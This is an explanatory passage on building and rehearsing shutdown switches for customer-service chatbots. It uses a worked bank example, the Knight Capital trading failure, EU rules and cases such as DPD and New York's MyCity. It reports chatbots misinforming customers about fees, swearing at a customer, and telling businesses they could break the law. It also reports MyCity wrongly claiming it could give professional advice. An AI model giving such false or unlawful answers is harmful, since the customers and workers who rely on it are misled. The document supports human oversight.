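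Developers call the return to an earlier version a rollback. It would work here because Thursday's version had the right prices. If the new fees had taken effect on Friday and the update had introduced them, a rollback would have brought back the outdated ones. The bank also has to restore the model, the instructions and the sources together, because it tested them together.

Fixed replies temporarily turn the chatbot into a scripted one. The bank can make this change quickly only if it has already approved the replies and kept them up to date, since an outdated reply about fees would repeat the error.

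### What one click must reach

Customers see one chatbot, but it may run in several places. If a bank's WhatsApp service uses a separate copy, an employee who switches off the chatbot on the website leaves that copy running. The switch has to cover the website, the app, WhatsApp and the telephone line.

The switch also has to cover conversations that have already begun. If each lasts eight minutes, about 37 are open at any moment, and about two of those concern fees. A switch that only blocks new conversations leaves these customers with the faulty version, and somebody who left the chat open over lunch could be told the wrong fee an hour later. The software should check the switch before it sends each message. Customers who are mid-conversation then need a short fixed message explaining that the chatbot is off and how to reach a person.

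A supplier may run part of the chatbot, or all of it, as Cass did with Tessa. In that case, the bank's button might only send a request to the supplier's support desk. The bank can keep its own switch by controlling the connection between its website and the supplier. Cutting that connection stops the messages, but the supplier's software may still have access to the bank's systems, so the bank has to withdraw that access as well.

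Closing the chat doesn't cancel actions the chatbot has already queued, and these are easy to forget. The chatbot may have ordered a replacement card that the card system will process at midnight, or scheduled an email that repeats the wrong fee. But cancelling everything could be worse, because a customer whose old card the chatbot has just blocked would be left without any card. The bank has to decide in advance which queued actions should finish, which should be cancelled and which should wait for a person to review them.

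The switch must leave the conversation logs alone, since the bank will need them to find the customers it misinformed.

### How much a faster switch saves

Nobody at the bank notices the wrong fees until 10:00 on Monday, because the reviewers review Thursday's conversations on Friday and do not work at weekends. Managers then take four hours to decide what to do, and technical staff need another hour to do it.

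| Stage | Time | Customers misinformed |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the fault | 72 hours | 1,000 |
| Deciding | 4 hours | 56 |
| Switching off, slow method | 1 hour | 14 |
| Switching off, fast method | 1 minute | Fewer than 1 |

About 1,050 customers are affected before the bank notices the problem and decides to switch the chatbot off. Buying a switch that works in a minute instead of an hour would spare about 14 others, just over 1% of the total.

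Detecting faults earlier would help far more. A random sample of 60 conversations has a 95% chance of containing one of these errors, and the bank reviews that many on an average day. If somebody had read Friday's conversations by 10:00 on Saturday, the bank would probably have found the fault two days sooner and spared about 670 customers.

Code that checks each fee the chatbot quotes against the cards department's price list could be faster still. If it found five wrong fees within an hour, it could send all fee questions to staff without waiting for approval, and a person would then decide whether to switch the topic back on. In this example, that would happen after about 20 minutes, when five customers had been given wrong fees. At the bank's usual rate of one harmful misstatement every seven hours, five in an hour would almost never occur by chance.

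### Who serves the customers afterwards

When a chatbot is switched off, employees have to answer its customers. If all 278 conversations an hour go to employees and each takes eight minutes, about 37 employees are fully busy (278 × 8 / 60). When the chatbot works normally and escalates one conversation in ten, about four employees are.

| What the bank switches off | Conversations an hour for staff | Employees fully busy |
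|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 | 4 |
| Fee questions | 40 | 5 |
| The language model, if fixed replies settle half of all conversations | 139 | 19 |
| Everything | 278 | 37 |

These figures are based on work spread evenly over 24 hours. If staff work only 11 hours a day and all customers wait for them, a full shutdown needs about 81 people, compared with eight on a normal day.

Suppose the bank turns everything off and can find only ten people to take over. They can handle 75 conversations an hour, so the queue grows by about 200 an hour. A customer who joins at the end of the first hour would wait more than two and a half hours, and most people will give up long before that. Managers who know this will hesitate to use the switch.

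New legal duties could make a limited fallback riskier. California's AB 1609 will still apply during a shutdown, though its good-faith standard may excuse a bank overwhelmed by an emergency. In October 2026 New York City proposed a rule for businesses with automated customer service (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). They would have to disclose the automation, offer customers a person, help them in a "reasonable and timely manner" and avoid repeatedly sending them to menus that do not answer their questions. If the city adopts the rule, a bank that replaces its language model with a few hundred fixed replies could break it unless staff are available to answer everything else.

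### Who may press the switch, and on what evidence

In *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, Duffus and May (2026) argue that a kill switch works only when the bank has specified which person can take the system offline, what conditions trigger that decision, and who must explain the failure to the regulator. A committee that shares this authority tends to stall when speed matters. A manager's authority also has little effect if the contract with the supplier doesn't give the bank the right to stop the system.

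Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services, surveyed 230 US banking professionals. About 72% named either kill-switch protocols or reporting AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared. The figure combines two answers, so it doesn't show how many banks lack a shutdown procedure. US banks can't expect regulators to write one soon, because the federal banking agencies left generative AI out of their revised guidance on model risk in April 2026.

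A single named owner will sometimes be asleep or on holiday, so if the chatbot runs all night, the bank needs someone on duty at every hour with the authority to switch it off. A shift supervisor could be allowed to disable one topic without approval, while a full shutdown would need a call to a senior manager, who should have a deputy. Restarting should be harder than stopping because it is a new decision to let customers use the chatbot. The person who approves the system should make that decision after seeing test results.

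How sure the supervisor needs to be depends on what each mistake costs. If an employee costs 30 euros an hour, sending fee questions to staff costs about 50 euros an hour, because it takes about 1.7 more employees. If the chatbot is giving wrong fees and the supervisor leaves it on, the bank loses about 180 euros an hour through 14 refunds of 9 euros and the staff time to correct the error with those customers. On these figures, she should disable the topic as soon as she thinks there is at least a 28% chance that the fault is real (50 / 180). The true threshold is lower, because the calculation leaves out customers' annoyance and damage to the bank's reputation.

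A full shutdown would cost about 1,000 euros an hour in extra staff to prevent the same loss of 180 euros. It makes sense only if the bank cannot locate the fault or fears something worse than wrong fees.

The supervisor can gather good evidence in 40 minutes by reading 20 conversations about fees. Normally about 1% of these conversations contain a harmful error, so two or more in 20 would occur by chance only about one time in 60. The bank could write "two wrong fees in 20 conversations" into its procedure as grounds for switching the chatbot off, so that the supervisor would not have to spend four hours persuading anyone.

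### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading firms faced this problem before companies had generative chatbots. The best-known case is Knight Capital, a US brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought by the US regulator, the SEC. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

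In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran its program for sending orders to the exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked his work. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once activated it. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter the old function used to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested the function.

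On 1 August, 212 customer orders set off the old function. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders long after the exchanges had filled the originals. Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and eventually lost over 460 million dollars, an average of more than 10 million a minute. A fast switch is worth a great deal when losses mount that quickly, but the bank's refunds come to only about 126 euros an hour.

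Between about 8:01 and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the fault. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop orders.

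Knight also had no procedure for halting the program and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians tried to repair the program while it was trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began to run the old function too. This rollback made things worse because part of the old system had changed in the meantime. The bank could make a similar mistake if it restored Thursday's instructions but left Friday's price list in place.

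Knight paid 12 million dollars to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule it adopted in 2010, which requires brokers to control the risks of their connection to the exchanges.

### The trading rule and where the comparison fails

*Article 12 Kill functionality*, part of a 2016 EU regulation, requires trading firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency, on any or all of the exchanges and other venues they are connected to. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order.

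One firm asked whether this meant a single button for everything. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, replied in *Kill functionality* (2017) that firms need not join all their systems into one piece of software and may combine switches with procedures. However, a firm should be able to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, at once with a single decision. In the trading software described in CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a user can cancel orders by customer, account, trader or algorithm from one screen, and then has to confirm the request.

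A bank could adopt ESMA's standard for its chatbot almost word for word. A single decision should be enough to stop the chatbot on every channel or on any one of them, and the log should identify the version that produced each reply. The number of buttons matters little, as long as the person on duty can press them all without help from colleagues.

The comparison fails for messages that customers have already received. Article 12 covers unexecuted orders, and the chatbot's equivalents are an unsent draft and a refund still in the queue. A delivered reply is more like a completed trade, but even completed trades can sometimes be reversed. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, a related regulation in the FCA handbook, a trading venue can cancel or revoke transactions after certain malfunctions of its own systems. A firm can also sell shares that it bought by mistake, though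 perhaps at a loss, as Knight found. If the chatbot has wrongly told a customer that withdrawals are free, the bank cannot undo that and can only write to her again. Deleting the wrong reply from her screen would be worse than leaving it, because she would lose the evidence for her complaint.

Trading errors are also easier to detect automatically than chatbot errors. Any program can check whether a position exceeds a limit of 2 million dollars, but it can detect that a chatbot has quoted the wrong fee only if somebody has given it the correct one.

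### Rehearsing a shutdown

Duffus and May do not regard a kill switch as a genuine safety control unless it has a tested fallback. But testing also carries risks. One weekend in October 2011, Knight used test data to rehearse disaster recovery. On Monday morning, one of its desks was still using that data to quote prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then added a check of the test data to a list for future rehearsals. The SEC faulted the firm for guarding only against a repeat of the same error and not considering whether other systems could also send wrong orders.

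The bank therefore has to finish each rehearsal by proving that normal service has returned. At 4:00 on a Sunday, staff could disable the chatbot's answers to fee questions for ten minutes. Testers would ask about a fee on every channel before, during and after the shutdown. They would record when the last generated answer arrived and check what happened to a card one of them had ordered a minute before the shutdown. At the end, they would compare the running version of the chatbot with the approved one.

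A rehearsal at 4:00 puts no strain on the staff who answer customers. To test them under load, the bank could send a tenth of its customers to employees instead of the chatbot for half an hour on a weekday. At the average rate, this adds 25 conversations an hour and keeps about three more employees busy.

Supervisors also need practice in deciding whether to switch the chatbot off. A colleague could hand the supervisor on duty a folder of invented conversations, without warning, and time how long she takes to decide. This takes almost no effort, and it addresses the stage in which the chatbot in the example above misinformed 56 customers, rather than the stage in which it misinformed 14.

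### The EU's stop button

The EU's AI Act will also require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stop them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able to interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article doesn't define a safe state. If a chatbot replaces bank cards, stopping after it blocks the old card but before it orders the new one shouldn't count as safe.

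Like the Act's logging duties, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that listed systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. For example, a bank that launched a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design could apparently run it for years without the stop button that the Act requires.

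The duty does not cover most customer-service chatbots. The European Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 classify a system that creates credit scores as high-risk, but not one that provides customer support about creditworthiness assessments, according to McCann FitzGerald's summary. So a chatbot that explains why a bank refused a loan would probably not need a stop button under the Act, although the program that scored the applicant would. A system that helps decide who gets unemployment benefit is also high-risk. The guidelines were open for comments until 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and the final version may classify these systems differently.

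### DPD and MyCity

For now, most organisations decide for themselves whether and when to switch a chatbot off. The parcel company DPD decided quickly. On 18 January 2024 (the date given by TechInformed), customer Ashley Beauchamp posted screenshots in which the company's chatbot swore at him and called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world". The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reports that DPD blamed an error after a system update and said it had immediately disabled the chat's "AI element". One post about the episode drew 800,000 views in 24 hours.

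DPD disabled only the part of its chatbot that had failed, and customers could still reach people by telephone and WhatsApp. The company gave no times, so outsiders cannot check how quickly it acted. The BBC reports that the story had spread before DPD made the change.

New York City took about 22 months to switch off MyCity, a chatbot that advised business owners on the city's rules. The city launched it in October 2023. On 29 March 2024, The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024), an investigation with the newsroom THE CITY, reported that the chatbot told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and restaurants they could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. The chatbot also wrongly told landlords they could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers.

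Four days later, Mayor Eric Adams confirmed that the chatbot would stay online while the city fixed it. The city added a warning against using the chatbot's answers as legal or professional advice. But The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the chatbot said yes when reporters asked whether they could use it for professional business advice. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the decision to leave it online "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

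The city had two arguments for keeping the chatbot. Adams and his chief adviser expected it to improve with use, as early online maps had. Kevin Kim, who headed the department for small businesses, had earlier praised it for serving people at any hour without putting them on hold. Both would be good reasons if most of its answers had been right, and The Markup's tests do not show how often it was wrong, because reporters chose the questions. But with the chatbot off, business owners could still have read the more than 2,000 city web pages it drew on. The city could also have disabled answers about tips, cash and housing on the first day and left the rest running. It later appeared to do something similar by limiting which questions the chatbot would answer.

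In January 2026, New York City's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the MyCity chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving while presenting a 12-billion-dollar budget gap. He put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to an update to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). On the chatbot's page, the city now tells visitors that the test has ended and directs them to its main website. Mamdani's team had read the reports that the chatbot gave unlawful advice, but he presented the closure mainly as a way to save money.

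The difference in speed probably has less to do with technology than with who the errors harmed. DPD's chatbot insulted the company itself, and anyone could see that this was a fault. Recognising MyCity's errors took some knowledge of the law, and they threatened waiters and tenants who might never learn that a chatbot had advised their employer or landlord. An organisation that waits for embarrassment before shutting down a chatbot will be slowest to act when the errors harm other people, which is a good reason to decide in advance what will trigger a shutdown.

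### People who depend on the chatbot

Shutting a chatbot down abruptly can also harm customers. A deaf customer may rely on the chat because she cannot use the telephone, and another customer may speak a language that none of the staff on duty speaks. Someone may use a mental health chatbot at three in the morning because nobody else is awake. For these people, losing the chatbot may be worse than getting a wrong answer about fees one time in 100.

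Dependence on a chatbot also makes its wrong answers more dangerous, because a person with nobody else to ask cannot check them. This is a strong reason to stop a chatbot that gives harmful advice, and few people would argue that NEDA should have kept Tessa running for its regular users. But the danger of wrong answers does little to justify leaving those users with nothing in Tessa's place.

When the bank switches its chatbot off, it can usually avoid leaving users with a blank page by keeping the most urgently needed functions that don't require a language model. Ordinary program code can block a lost card or display an emergency number. If one conversation in 100 concerned a lost card, there would be about three an hour, and one employee could answer them in the chat all night. A mental health service could also keep its crisis contacts on the screen, although a telephone number is a poor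 substitute for a conversation someone has come to rely on.

Advance notice helps when the closure is not an emergency. Woebot's users got an email before the app closed. A chatbot that is giving dangerous advice can't stay on for weeks while people prepare, but the organisation can still write to regular users on the day it shuts down, explain what has happened and tell them where else to get help.

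Managers may also be reluctant to switch off a chatbot that the business depends on. Duffus and May warn that a kill switch has no practical value if managers won't use it because doing so would stop critical business processes. That reluctance will grow as customers rely more on the chatbot, so the fallback has to be ready before they start to rely on it. Whoever approves the system could require this at launch, for example by limiting the chatbot to the number of customers that fixed replies and the available staff could serve without it.
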